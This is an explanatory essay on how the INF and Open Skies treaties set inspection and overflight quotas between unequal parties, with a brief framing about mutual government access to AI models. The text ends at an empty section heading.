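# Inspection quotas between unequal parties in the INF and Open Skies treaties, and what they suggest for mutual access to AI models

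## What were the two treaties, and why did they limit the number of inspections?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992 let rival states send military staff to inspect each other up to a fixed number of times a year. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases to check that the missiles were gone. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, more than thirty states, most of them European, opened their airspace to unarmed aircraft with cameras. The parties to both treaties differed greatly in how much there was to inspect, so negotiators had to decide whether a country with more to inspect should also receive more visits. Two governments that wanted to examine each other's AI models would face much the same decision.

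### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. Soviet forces began to deploy it in 1977. In 1979 NATO decided to negotiate and, if the talks failed, to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe, according to *INF Treaty*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. The talks opened in 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and returned in 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

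The INF treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world and with any kind of warhead. Each side had three years to destroy its missiles, but only eighteen months for those with a range under 1,000 kilometres. In the data they exchanged at the signing, which the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reproduces, the Soviet Union listed 1,752 missiles and the United States 859. Reagan used this imbalance to argue for the treaty when he asked the Senate to approve it. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) stresses that both sides would go to zero from "markedly asymmetrical starting points that favored the Soviet Union".

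By mid-May 1991 the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 of their declared missiles. The right to inspect lasted another ten years, until 31 May 2001. The ban ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

### The Treaty on Open Skies

Open Skies is the older idea, dating from July 1955, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. Moscow refused, saying the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, this time for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Negotiations began in February 1990, and the first members signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, after both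 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The treaty took effect almost ten years later, on 1 January 2002. Every state required to accept eight or more flights a year, including Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, had to ratify it first, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

A state had to give at least 72 hours' notice of a flight. Its crew could then fly over any point of the host's territory, including military bases, with cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar. The treaty limited the resolution of the images, but an analyst could still recognise a fighter aircraft or an artillery piece. The host received a copy of everything the crew recorded, and other members could buy one. Satellites could already take pictures that were as good or better, but many members had no such satellites. The treaty also aimed to build familiarity through joint flights, according to the Arms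 Control Association.

Open Skies therefore differs from the INF Treaty in two ways. Its members flew over each other with cameras and did not inspect anything on the ground. It also did not limit weapons or require members to destroy or declare any, so flights could build confidence or help to check other agreements, but Open Skies itself set no limits for them to verify. The preamble, in the text published by the Government of Canada, promises observation "on the basis of equity and effectiveness". In practice, equity meant unequal numbers of flights, from 42 a year over the United States to two over Portugal. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, after years of mutual complaints about restrictions on flights, leaving 32 members.

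### Why states ration inspections

An inspection gives the visiting state some assurance that its rival is keeping the agreement, but inspectors rarely see only what the agreement covers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on verifying AI agreements between states, cites the arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman for the point that this access can also reveal weaknesses the visiting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is greatest where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

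Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could stay permanently at the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, that had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. They had no right to inspect the bases where SS-25s were deployed, even though an SS-20 might in principle have been hidden there. The negotiators agreed on a less intrusive check instead. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at one of these bases so that American satellites could see inside. The White House told the Senate that the treaty's inspections were meant to help verify Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces and intelligence sites outside its scope.

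Cost was another reason to limit inspections, though it seems to have mattered less than secrecy. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to run its side of the INF inspections. The host had to transport each visiting team to the chosen site within nine hours of learning which site it was. Open Skies members needed certified aircraft, and at their 2010 review conference they worried about how to keep old ones flying and pay for digital cameras.

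A yearly limit on inspections caps both what the host exposes and what the inspections cost. The inspections can still provide assurance if the host cannot predict where the inspectors will go, because a government that might cheat at any of a hundred places has to consider that inspectors could visit any of them. It is hard to determine how many visits are enough for that, and American and Soviet leaders failed to settle the question in 1963.

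### Three inspections or seven

Those talks were about a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone would sometimes have to visit the site. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three such inspections a year, while the United States asked for twenty, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

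Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, returned to an offer of two or three inspections in December 1962, apparently believing that he was accepting an American proposal. Soviet diplomats had understood the American negotiator Arthur Dean to say that Washington might accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already far fewer than the twelve to twenty the United States had demanded earlier. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that the conversations were informal and took place without an interpreter. By the spring of 1963, the American figure was seven and the Soviet figure was three.

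Khrushchev based his number on how much exposure he would tolerate, while the Americans based theirs on the risk of cheating. He wrote in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and was conceding two or three only to get an agreement, and he often said that more than three would amount to spying. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a White House meeting to expect about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would make detection likely enough to rule out a significant test.

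Some arithmetic shows what was at stake. Suppose that 60 suspicious events occur in a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose events at random. With three inspections they have a 5 per cent chance of visiting the right one, and with seven about 12 per cent. Neither figure would frighten anybody. But suppose that a useful test programme takes five explosions. The chance of visiting at least one of them is then

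$$1-\binom{60-n}{5}\Big/\binom{60}{5}$$

for *n* inspections, which comes to 23 per cent for three, 47 per cent for seven and 88 per cent for twenty. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious events first and do better than this. On the other hand, they would still have to find the exact spot and recognise what they saw, and General Maxwell Taylor raised doubts on both counts at the same meeting.

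John McCone, the director of the CIA, disputed the case for a small quota, which assumed that the Soviet Union would learn little from an isolated test and could not hide a series. McCone thought that with careful planning and several test locations, it could hide a series and learn something of military value from it. Neither three nor seven inspections would have met that objection. Daley concludes that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and this seems right, even for the American figure. The 60 events were a technical estimate, but whether a 47 per cent chance of a visit is enough depends on how much the cheater fears being caught, which seismologists could not measure.

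Both sides looked for ways around the dispute over the number. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measure while Soviet officials took the inspectors to the site, so that they would see little on the way. In April he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a single quota covering several years, which would let a party keep unused inspections from a quiet year for one with more suspicious events. Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also describes a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and thought that the rest would follow easily, while the Western leaders wanted to agree first on how an inspection would work. The Western order was better, because seven escorted visits to a small patch of ground may expose less than three visits by a team that can go where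 it likes.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that on-site inspections were unnecessary because the treaty did not cover underground tests.

### Ways of counting

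An *inspection quota* is the maximum number of inspections or flights that a party may carry out, or must accept, in a year. Under Open Skies, a state's *passive quota* is the number of flights it must accept over its own territory, and its *active quota* is the number it may carry out over other states' territory.

Under an *equal quota*, each party can carry out the same number of inspections, regardless of how much there is to inspect on each side. The INF Treaty at first allowed each side twenty short-notice inspections a year, although the Soviet Union had 130 inspectable sites and the United States had 31. Under a *proportional quota*, the number of inspections rises with how much the inspected party has declared. At one inspection a year for every five declared sites, a country with fifty sites would receive ten visits and a country with ten sites would receive two. The passive quotas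 of Open Skies were similar to this, but they roughly followed a country's size rather than a list of its bases.

An *event-driven inspection* follows a declared event, such as the destruction of a batch of missiles or the closing of a base, and does not count against a yearly quota. There are as many inspections as there are events. An event would also have prompted each of the visits discussed in 1963, but they do not fit this definition because nobody would have declared the event and every visit would have counted against the quota.

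With AI, the thing to be examined is a model, and *model access* means permission for an outside evaluator to test or examine it. Access comes in three depths:

- *Black-box access* covers the model's answers only. The evaluator sends in questions or tasks and studies what comes back, much as an ordinary user could.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, for instance the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it might have written next.
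- *White-box access* covers the model's internal workings in full, including its weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine everything the model does. Anyone who manages to copy the weights can run the model.

These depths differ much more than escorted and unescorted visits to a missile base do, so the Western objection of 1963 applies more strongly here. The number of examinations means little until the parties have agreed what one examination includes. Suppose they have agreed, and one state has many advanced models while the other has only a few. Should each get the same number of examinations, or should the state with more models have to accept more?

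## How did the INF Treaty divide inspections between 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones?

While there were missiles to destroy under the INF Treaty, most inspections followed from what a party had declared, so American inspectors made many more visits than Soviet ones. But both sides had the same quota of surprise visits. Article XI of the treaty, formally the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (1987), sets out five types of inspection, and an attached protocol contains the detailed rules.

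The lists of sites covered repair shops, storage depots, training schools and test ranges as well as missile bases. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, gives two reasons why the Soviet list was so much longer. The Soviet Union had 1,000 more missiles to give up, and it spread them over many small bases, while the United States kept its own at a few large ones in Western Europe. Greenham Common in England held 101 cruise missiles and Comiso in Italy held 108. In the updated lists of June 1988, the average American site had 27 missiles and the average Soviet site 14, so the comparison of 130 sites with 31 overstates how much more the Soviet Union had to show inspectors.

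### Inspections that followed the declarations

*Baseline inspections* checked the lists. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit every base and support facility the other had declared, apart from missile factories. In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites. The only site they left out was the assembly plant at Votkinsk, where a permanent team was moving in. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections, in the United States and in the five allied countries that had American missiles or had prepared bases for them.

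The Americans used twenty teams of ten for these inspections, and the Air Force flew to or from Moscow almost every day. At times, according to Harahan, fewer than 15 of the inspection agency's 120 staff were left in Washington. The inspectors mostly counted. The first American team, under Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, took about eight hours to go through an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia and compare what it found with the Soviet list. One special team from each side also measured and weighed the other's missiles and launchers, and later inspectors used these figures to tell banned missiles from other large objects.

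*Elimination inspections* were the only type that a party had to carry out. The White House told the Senate that every other type was a right, which a party could choose not to use. Neither side could destroy a missile without the other side's inspectors present, and the inspectors stayed until the work was finished. American crews burned the rocket motors of their Pershing missiles and cut up their cruise missiles. Soviet crews blew up most of their missiles and disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them.

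| Side | Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | Range of 500 to 1,000 km | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |
| United States | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed a little over twice as many missiles as the United States, and the ratio of elimination inspections was about the same. The Americans sent 129 teams to watch Soviet missiles being destroyed, and American escorts accompanied Soviet teams on 64 such inspections.

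*Close-out inspections* confirmed that a site had gone out of use. To close a site, its owner had to remove the missiles and launchers, demolish the structures built for them and stop all related work. The other side then had 60 days to inspect the site, which counted as closed even if no inspection took place. In practice, both sides inspected every site that the other declared closed. Sixteen Soviet sites and five American ones were already empty when the treaty took effect, and for these a single visit served as both baseline and close-out inspection.

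Over the three years of destruction, American teams carried out 50, then 36, then 47 close-out inspections, while Soviet teams carried out 7, 0 and 24. Soviet teams carried out none in the second year because the United States closed no sites between June 1989 and June 1990. Its large European bases stayed in use until near the end of the three years.

Any event-driven inspection has a weakness, which is that the host chooses the time and place and has finished preparing the site before the inspectors see it. Such visits can confirm that a declared missile is gone, but they are unlikely to catch a host that is hiding something.

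The inspections could also be exhausting. One American team under Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan spent two weeks watching the destruction of SS-12s in Kazakhstan and two more watching SS-20 launches in Siberia. It then crossed to the Pacific coast to close out a single base. The team had travelled 37,000 kilometres in five weeks when it returned to Washington.

### The equal quota

*Short-notice inspections* were meant to surprise the inspected side. The inspecting side chose the date and the site, which could be a working base or one that had already closed. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. By 31 May 1991, each side had used all 60 allowed in the first three years.

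By then the missiles were gone and both sides had declared every site closed. The remaining 125 inspections on each side could only check that no missiles had come back, which may be why the negotiators let the quota shrink. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said in an interview in Latvia at the end of 1988 that he expected his inspectors to return "but infrequently", since the bases would be empty.

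Harahan gives the following counts for the first three years, plus a few close-out inspections in the summer of 1991.

| Type of inspection | What set the number | By the United States | By the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sites the host had declared | 114 | 31 |
| Elimination | The host's schedule of destruction | 129 | 64 |
| Close-out | Sites the host had closed | 133 | 31 |
| Short-notice | Equal quota | 60 | 60 |
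| Portal monitoring | One factory each | Permanent | Permanent |

Adding up the columns would count some visits twice, because the early close-outs were also baseline inspections. In May 1991 Lajoie's successor, Major General Robert Parker, put the totals at more than 400 American inspections and more than 230 Soviet ones. The Soviet column adds up to less than his figure. Its least reliable number is probably the elimination count, which counts American escort teams rather than Soviet inspections.

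By Parker's figures, the Americans made less than twice as many visits as the Soviets, although the Soviet Union had more than four times as many sites. This was partly because both sides had the same quota of surprise visits. Twenty a year could reach about two thirds of the American sites but less than a sixth of the Soviet ones, which affected each side's chance of catching a violation.

### From the airport to the signed report

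At least sixteen hours before landing for a short-notice inspection, the inspecting side sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of communication offices in Washington and Moscow. The message gave the arrival time, the inspectors' names and the hour at which their leader would identify the site, but not the site itself.

The team had to land at the listed airport closest to the site it planned to inspect. An American team that flew to Moscow rather than Ulan-Ude, in Siberia, therefore revealed which part of the country it planned to inspect. The Soviets still could not guess much about the exact site, because Moscow served an area with 72 bases and support facilities. Soviet escorts met the team at the airport and checked its equipment.

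Between four and twenty-four hours after landing, the team leader named the site and gave its coordinates. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. After the first hour, they could not remove any missile, launcher or other item covered by the treaty from the site until the inspectors had seen it. An hour is too short to empty a base, though a crew that was ready to go might have driven a single mobile launcher out and risked detection by satellite.

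On arrival the inspectors heard a briefing of up to an hour on safety rules and, at a working base, on what was kept there and where. They then had 24 hours to inspect the site. If the escorts agreed, the team could stay for another eight hours, but no team did in the first three years. A team had no more than ten members, at least two of whom spoke the hosts' language, and it could split into groups of two or more. It usually had good reason to post some inspectors at the exits, because no vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had checked it.

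The inspectors brought simple equipment. Harahan lists measuring tapes, portable scales, torches, compasses, seals, a radiation detector and two Polaroid cameras. The inspectors could not use the cameras themselves, but they could ask the escorts to photograph anything the escorts could not explain. Each side kept a print.

At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were about 50 centimetres shorter than those in the official photographs, and that some of the training missiles differed from others. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who led the American escorts, recalled that the inspectors suspected the United States had more models than it had declared. He and the Air Force staff spent about an hour explaining the differences between the training missiles. The inspectors noted in their report that the training missiles were not all alike, but did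 not allege a violation. If they had still been dissatisfied, their government could have taken the matter to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva.

After the inspection, the team had four hours to write its report at the site. The report could contain only facts, such as the number of missiles and launchers present. The leaders of both teams signed it, and each side kept a copy. The inspectors then went back to the airport and had to leave the country within 24 hours. They could not go straight on to a second site, so each of the 20 yearly visits needed its own flight and advance message.

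### What inspectors could not see

Size was the main limit on what inspectors could see within the fence. They could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold an item they were looking for, such as a missile, a missile stage or a launcher. They could measure anything smaller from the outside but could not have it opened, so a base commander did not have to show them his filing cabinets, radios or other small items.

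Inspectors could also look at a missile from the outside and measure it, but they had no right to examine its warhead or guidance system. If the hosts said that a container held one banned missile, and it was too small to hold two, the inspectors had to accept that. If the hosts said that a container of the same size did not hold a banned missile, the inspectors could weigh it or look inside. This focuses inspections where they are most useful, because a state that wants to keep forbidden missiles has little to gain from claiming that an empty container holds one.

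Inspectors had even less freedom at bases that had already closed, where the hosts made all the measurements at the inspectors' request. If a large object was covered, the hosts had to prove that it was not a banned missile, but they could choose how, for instance by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object.

The hardest case was the SS-25, a modern missile that the treaty did not cover. The Soviet Union planned to turn some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 canister, but opening every canister would have shown the Americans the SS-25 itself.

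The negotiators found a way to tell the two apart from outside. Warheads give off neutrons, and the three on an SS-20 produced a different pattern from the single one on an SS-25. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and recorded the neutrons coming from canisters whose contents both sides agreed on. In December 1989 the two governments settled the procedure for later inspections, which Harahan describes in detail:

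1. The inspectors set up their detector outside each canister and measured the neutrons, while the hosts watched and kept their own record.
2. Both sides compared the result with the reference measurement from 1989.
3. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile counted as permitted.
4. If they differed by more, the hosts had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.
5. When all the measurements were done, the inspectors could pick any one canister and have it opened, whatever the detector had shown.

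A margin of 50 per cent was enough because the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. The last step guarded against unforeseen tricks, since the hosts could not know which canister the inspectors would choose. It required the hosts to let the inspectors see one SS-25 per visit. These procedures applied only to SS-25 bases that had once held SS-20s. At the other SS-25 bases, the Americans could only observe by satellite, with the garage roofs open.

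### Votkinsk and Magna

The two sides had formally equal rights to *portal monitoring*, a round-the-clock watch on missile factories. Each could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants for up to thirteen years, but the inspectors could not go inside.

This monitoring existed because the Americans wanted to check what left the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which went on assembling SS-25s after the SS-20 was banned. The two missiles had similar first stages. Inspectors could weigh and measure every railcar large enough to hold an SS-20 and X-ray the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. They were looking for small differences, such as the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

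The United States had no factory like this because it was not making any missile that resembled one of its banned ones. A rule that covered only such factories would have put American inspectors in Russia but no Soviet inspectors in America. The negotiators therefore required each party to admit inspectors to any plant where it assembled a missile with a stage resembling one from a banned missile. A party with no such plant had to admit them to a former missile factory that both sides agreed on.

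The two sides agreed on Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 to 1987. Harahan says that the United States offered it "for reasons of reciprocity". In early July 1988, 24 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk and about as many Soviet inspectors moved to Magna.

The two posts were not equally valuable. The Americans at Votkinsk had something new to check each time a missile came out. The Soviets at Magna could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles, which gave them some assurance that nobody had gone back to making Pershing motors there. But the United States had accepted the Soviet post mainly in exchange for its own at Votkinsk, and the treaty made access to Magna depend on what happened at Votkinsk. If Votkinsk stopped assembling SS-25s for twelve months in a row after the second year, both sides lost the right to watch a factory,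 and the Soviet team would have had to leave Utah because of a change in Russia.

The negotiators sometimes accepted unequal inspection rights. Both sides had the right to have garage roofs opened, but the White House told the Senate that the United States had no bases where this right would apply. In letters exchanged the day before the signing, the Soviet Union also gave the United States the right to make up to six inspections of former SS-4 missile silos, and received no matching right. So a country could accept one-way inspections when only it had the thing to be inspected, at least if the inspections were few and the silos were already out of use. Allowing a permanent foreign team at a working missile factory was a much larger concession, and the Soviet Union got a team of its own in exchange.

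### Inspections on allied soil

Twelve of the 31 American sites were in Western Europe: six in West Germany, two each in Britain and Belgium, and one each in Italy and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union had sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The treaty calls these seven states *basing countries*. None of them was a party to the treaty, so each had to agree separately to let inspectors in. The five Western governments did so in an agreement they signed with the United States in Brussels three days after the treaty was signed.

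Article XI protected basing countries by barring either side from using more than half of a year's short-notice inspections in any one of them. That allowed each side at most ten visits a year to each country for the first three years, then seven, and finally five. The limit did not apply to the territory of the United States or the Soviet Union, where the other side could use its whole quota.

The White House reported this rule to the Senate without giving a reason for it, but it was probably meant to keep a third country from having to host all the inspections that Washington and Moscow had agreed on. Without the limit, Soviet inspectors could have made all 20 of their yearly visits to West Germany, which had half of the American sites in Europe. The limit applied to both sides, but it mattered more to the Soviet inspectors, because most Soviet sites were in the Soviet Union itself.

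Small numbers of sites caused another problem, for which the treaty had no remedy. The two sides had the same number of surprise inspections, but the Soviet ones were often easier to predict. Inspectors had to land in the country they meant to inspect, and each Western basing country had a single airport for them. A Soviet team that flew to Rome could only be going to Comiso, and one that flew to Brussels had two possible sites. The Americans and their allies therefore knew the site, or nearly knew it, before the team leader named it. An American team in Moscow could be going to any of dozens of bases.

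### Why Washington settled for the listed sites

All five types of inspection took place at sites that the host had listed. Inspectors had no right to visit any other building, even if American intelligence suspected that missiles were hidden there. Washington had first demanded inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union at any time, but it retreated from that demand in 1987, once Moscow was ready to accept intrusive inspection that would apply in America too.

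The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years. As long as Moscow refused, American agencies could ask for extensive access without having to open their own sites. Soviet acceptance meant that Soviet officers might ask to see any laboratory, arms factory or intelligence post in the United States.

Documents from the time show how much this worried American officials, although most were written after the decision. The clearest evidence concerns missile factories, which were closed to both sides' inspectors except for the monitoring at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna. The White House told the Senate that the United States had insisted on keeping them closed "for reasons of national security".

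Harahan reports that in December 1987 the heads of the armed services were concerned about Soviet inspectors on American bases, which was one reason the task force planning the new inspection agency wanted it inside the Defense Department. The director of the FBI selected one of the agency's three deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence. At a Maryland factory that had once made launchers for Pershing missiles, managers held practice inspections for months and gave security briefings to more than 4,000 employees to prepare for a single Soviet visit in August 1988. The factory was on the list, so its managers knew that inspectors would come. If the treaty had given a right to inspect anywhere, every sensitive plant in the country would have had to prepare in the same way.

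Another possible explanation is that the treaty had become easier to verify. In July 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up all of its missiles in these classes, after years of trying to keep some. If a state may keep a hundred missiles, a satellite picture of one does not prove cheating, and somebody has to count them all. Under a complete ban, any missile that remains after the deadline for destroying it is evidence of cheating. Even before the deadline, a missile seen outside the listed sites was a violation unless it was moving between them.

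This is a good argument, but it explains why Washington could retreat better than why it wanted to. A complete ban does not help anyone see a missile inside an unlisted building. American officials also acted as if the problem remained. In 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and arms negotiator Paul Nitze told a Senate committee that the next treaty, on long-range missiles, might well include some form of inspection at any time and in any place. Fear of what Soviet inspectors would see in America seems to have been the stronger motive.

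In September 1988, after the baseline inspections, Lajoie said that his inspectors could go to particular sites to look for particular information, and that they came back more confident about those sites. He said this was not "an anytime/anywhere regime".

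## How did Open Skies set flight quotas for countries of very different size?

Open Skies had no list of sites like the INF Treaty's, so the negotiators could not count declared bases to decide how many flights each country should accept. Instead, they wrote a number for each country into Annex A of the treaty, which NTI reproduces.

| Flights to accept each year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia with Belarus |
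| 12 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Benelux, Denmark, Poland, Romania |
| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

Benelux means Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which the treaty treats as one member for most purposes. Russia and Belarus chose to share a quota. Georgia also signed, but it had not taken part in the negotiations and had no quota at first. The passive quotas add up to 225 flights a year, and the two largest make up more than a third of the total.

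### Who could fly over whom

A passive quota set how many flights a country had to accept. Article III contains the rules for deciding who would make them.

Each year, the members divided up the next year's flights in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that decides by consensus. Each state received active quotas for flights over particular countries, for instance three over Russia and Belarus and one over Ukraine, which added up to its total active quota. If the members could not agree within three weeks on who should fly over a particular country, the previous year's distribution for that country stood. A government therefore could not close its airspace by refusing to agree, but any member could stop another from getting more flights than it had the year before.

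A state's total active quota, the number of flights it could make over other states, could not exceed its total passive quota, the number it had to accept. Portugal had to accept two flights, so it could make at most two.

Each state also had the right to make as many flights over another state as that state could make over it. If Russia and Belarus could make three flights over Germany, Germany could claim three over them. A state could choose to make fewer, so the two numbers could differ.

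These two rules fit together neatly. Write $a_{ij}$ for the number of flights that state *i* may make over state *j*, and $P_i$ for the passive quota of state *i*. Suppose that every other state claims exactly as many flights over *i* as *i* has over it. Then *i* has to accept

$$\sum_j a_{ji}=\sum_j a_{ij}\le P_i$$

flights. The middle sum is the total active quota of *i*, which cannot exceed $P_i$, so the matching claims never come to more flights than *i* has agreed to accept. If Russia and Belarus could make 60 flights a year while accepting only 42, other states could claim 60 in return and some of them would have to go without. In practice the guarantee is a little weaker than this, because a state may also fly over a country that does not fly over it, and those flights use up places too.

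The treaty also capped the number of flights one state could make over another. The limit was half of the observing state's total active quota, rounded up, or half of the observed state's total passive quota, whichever was less. If every state used its full quota, the United States could make at most 21 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus, and Germany at most six. Russia and Belarus could make at most six of the 12 flights over Germany. The cap was meant to keep a few large states from taking all the flights over the countries that everyone wanted to observe.

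A state could give another state some of its flights over a country if that country agreed. The cap still applied to the state that received the flights.

States could form groups in two ways. Russia and Belarus pooled all their quotas, so a single flight could cross both countries and count once, and visitors could make all 42 flights over Russia. In a looser kind of group, each member kept its own passive quota, but members could swap active quotas without asking the countries they meant to fly over. The members of the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West European states, planned to form a group of this looser kind. A single flight over several of its members would count as one flight for each of them.

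In return for the swapping, outsiders could make up to 50 per cent more flights over one member of the group than their quota there, rounded up, as long as they made fewer over the other members. Russia and Belarus, which had a quota of three flights over Germany, could have made five by giving up two over, say, France and Italy.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the main forum for East-West security talks, could also request "extraordinary" flights that would not count against any country's quota. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), the purpose was to assure a country at short notice that its neighbour was not massing forces for an attack. However, the country to be overflown had to consent, and a government preparing an attack would have a strong reason to refuse.

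### Did the quotas follow territory?

Most descriptions of the treaty say the quotas depended on size. Bush's message to the Senate in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* calls them "loosely scaled to size", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) says they "are based loosely on the size of their territory".

Quotas rise with territory at the extremes, but not for many countries in between. Canada is slightly larger than the United States but has less than a third of its quota. Spain is larger than Germany but accepts four flights to Germany's 12. Iceland, with a fifth of Spain's territory, also accepts four.

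If quotas had been strictly proportional to area, with Russia and Belarus accepting 42 flights a year, the United States and Canada would each have accepted about 24, Germany fewer than one, and Portugal one every four or five years. No state could make more flights than it accepted, so Germany could have made hardly any. European states that wanted to observe Russia themselves therefore needed passive quotas far above their share of the land.

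But flights also differ in length, and the negotiators took account of this. Annex A sets the maximum distance of a flight from each airfield where flights may begin, from 250 kilometres in the Faroe Islands to 6,500 kilometres at Vorkuta and Magadan in Russia. Multiplying a country's quota by its longest permitted flight, and dividing by its area, gives a fairer comparison:

$$\text{flight distance per unit of area}=\frac{\text{passive quota}\times\text{longest permitted flight}}{\text{area}}$$

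For the United States, this is 42 flights × 4,900 kilometres, or 205,800 kilometres a year. Its area is 9.83 million square kilometres, so the quota allows about 21 kilometres of flight for every 1,000 square kilometres. The table uses standard figures for total area and counts only the European part of France.

| Country | Quota | Longest flight (km) | Area (thousand sq km) | Flights per million sq km | Flight distance per 1,000 sq km (km) |
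|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 12 | 6,000 | 9,980 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Spain | 4 | 1,300 | 506 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Russia with Belarus | 42 | 6,500 | 17,310 | 2.4 | 16 |
| United States | 42 | 4,900 | 9,830 | 4.3 | 21 |
| Turkey | 12 | 1,500 | 784 | 15 | 23 |
| France | 12 | 1,400 | 552 | 22 | 30 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1,700 | 92 | 22 | 37 |
| Germany | 12 | 1,200 | 357 | 34 | 40 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 2,100 | 604 | 20 | 42 |
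| United Kingdom | 12 | 1,500 | 244 | 49 | 74 |

The quotas were not proportional to territory. If they had been, the last column would show about the same figure for every country, but the figures range from 7 to 74. The longer flights allowed over large countries narrow the gap. Germany has 28 times as many flights per unit of area as Canada, but only about six times as much flight distance per unit of area.

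The figures in the last column are upper bounds because they assume that visitors use every flight in the quota and always start from the airfield with the longest distance limit. Flights from Elmendorf in Alaska, for example, can cover only 3,000 kilometres. If all flights started from the airfield with the shortest limit, the figure would be about 13 for the United States, 12 for Russia with Belarus and 6 for Canada. Germany would stay at 40 because both of its airfields have the same limit. The difference between the United States and Russia may therefore not be meaningful, but the difference between either of them and Germany is real.

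The choice of airfield matters even more for Denmark, because its territory includes Greenland. Six flights of 5,600 kilometres each over Greenland would come to about 15 kilometres for every 1,000 square kilometres of the whole kingdom. Six flights over Denmark proper, where the limit is 800 kilometres per flight, would come to more than 110 kilometres for every 1,000 square kilometres of that smaller area.

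Annex A gives no formula, and it is hard to find one that fits the quotas. They seem to fall into a few classes, with 42 for the two great powers, 12 for a middle group and two to seven for everybody else. Most of the middle group had large armed forces, so military strength probably mattered more than land area. Canada fits this explanation badly, but its quota may have another reason.

### Where the numbers came from

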